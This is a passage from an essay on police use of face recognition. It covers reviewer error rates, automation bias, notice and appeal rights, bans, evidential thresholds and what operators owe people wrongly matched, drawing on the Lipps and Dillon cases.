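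Suppose a reviewer with a 30% error rate checks the 1,090 flags from the first example. The reviewer would approve 63 of the 90 people whom police want and 300 of the 1,000 others, so 17% of the approved flags would be right. A second reviewer with the same error rate who judges independently would raise this to 33%, but together the two would have rejected about half of the wanted people. If the second reviewer trusts the first, the share stays at 17%. Reviewers can also defer to the software, a tendency known as automation bias, and a figure like "93%" probably encourages it.

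People and software can work well together if they judge separately. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues combined the ratings of one trained examiner with those of the best program they tested. This was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. The examiners had not seen the program's scores, whereas the reviewer in a typical police search sees only people the software has already picked out for their resemblance to the person sought.

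### Notice, appeal and limits on use

Judges and defendants can challenge a match only if they know about it. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled in *State v. Arteaga* that a defendant was entitled to details of the face search that had led to him, including information about the software. Full notice would cover the picture, the other candidates and their scores, and any searches that found nothing. In the Dillon case, disclosing the searches that found nothing might have been enough to stop the warrant. Notice takes little effort compared with the other remedies, and police already have the information.

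An appeal corrects mistakes only after the harm has begun, so its speed matters as much as its fairness. The bank records that cleared Lipps existed on the day of her arrest. If someone had been required to ask her within 48 hours where she had been, she might have gone home in July. A clinic or factory that passes uncertain cases to a human reviewer can plan for the wait, but when the police are uncertain about someone they have jailed, that person waits in jail.

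The strictest remedy is to ban some uses. At least twenty American jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, have banned police face recognition, and Maryland, Montana and other states restrict it. A ban prevents every wrongful arrest caused by a false match, but it also gives up every correct lead. Less strict rules could allow searches only for serious crimes, reject poor pictures, or require a minimum match score suited to the size of the photo collection. The British police chiefs' experience suggests that such limits are hard to keep because the lost leads were obvious within weeks, while the wrongful suspicions they prevented were harder to see.

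### What an operator owes a person

The threshold rule from the beginning weighs the harm of a false positive against the harm of a false negative. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a false positive is ten times as harmful as a false negative, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Police can arrest someone on far weaker evidence than a conviction requires, but 8% is a long way below 91%.

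This rule may be enough for objects. If a classifier mislabels a snail, only the person who wanted the right label loses anything. But applying the rule to people means adding up harms that fall on different individuals. Lipps lost her home because of a bank fraud investigation that would have benefited others, and no number of solved cases makes up for her loss. An operator who considers only the total can always justify a few such losses if there are enough successes elsewhere.

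Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, call evidence sensitive if it would probably have been different had the accused been innocent. A search that always returns its closest match does badly on this test, because it returns someone whether or not the culprit is in the collection. Lipps's bank records do well, because she could hardly have made those purchases in Tennessee while committing fraud in Fargo. Enoch and colleagues connect sensitivity to people's incentives to obey the law, because obeying the law doesn't protect people from evidence that would be the same whatever they did.

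Courts accept matches from DNA databases, which work in a similar way, as strong evidence. But a DNA laboratory can estimate how often a stranger would match a full profile, which may be less than one time in a billion. If face searches had error rates that low for pictures of the quality police actually use, with no large gaps between groups, much of the objection to relying on them would disappear. The objection is therefore to relying on a resemblance when no one has measured how often such matches are wrong, and it would apply equally to a detective who searched a million photographs by hand.

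A person can also dispute the label. Dillon told the investigator, "You've got the wrong guy," and described a scar that police could have compared with the footage. A cow mislabelled by an image classifier can't offer such evidence. An operator who ignores what the person says wrongs them and also discards some of the best evidence available. This is a practical reason to hear people before acting on a label, and to demand much more certainty when they can't be heard, as with a target in a war.

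A label can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. Nobody was jailed because Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas, and in an average error rate the mistake counts the same as confusing a chair with a stool. But racists have long compared Black people to apes, and the label repeated that insult regardless of anyone's intentions. A developer who wants to account for this has to decide in advance which confusions are intolerable and test for them separately.

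After a mistake, the operator owes the person release, a corrected record and compensation for what they lost. Dillon's mugshot stayed on a county website until a television reporter intervened, and in Nick's case a police report remained after a judge ordered it expunged. An apology requires the least of the operator, yet it has been hard to obtain. According to Dillon's lawyers, no agency has apologized. Fargo's interim police chief told A&E Crime + Investigation that the original investigation of Lipps "could have been more complete", but did not apologize and added that prosecutors might still refile the charges.
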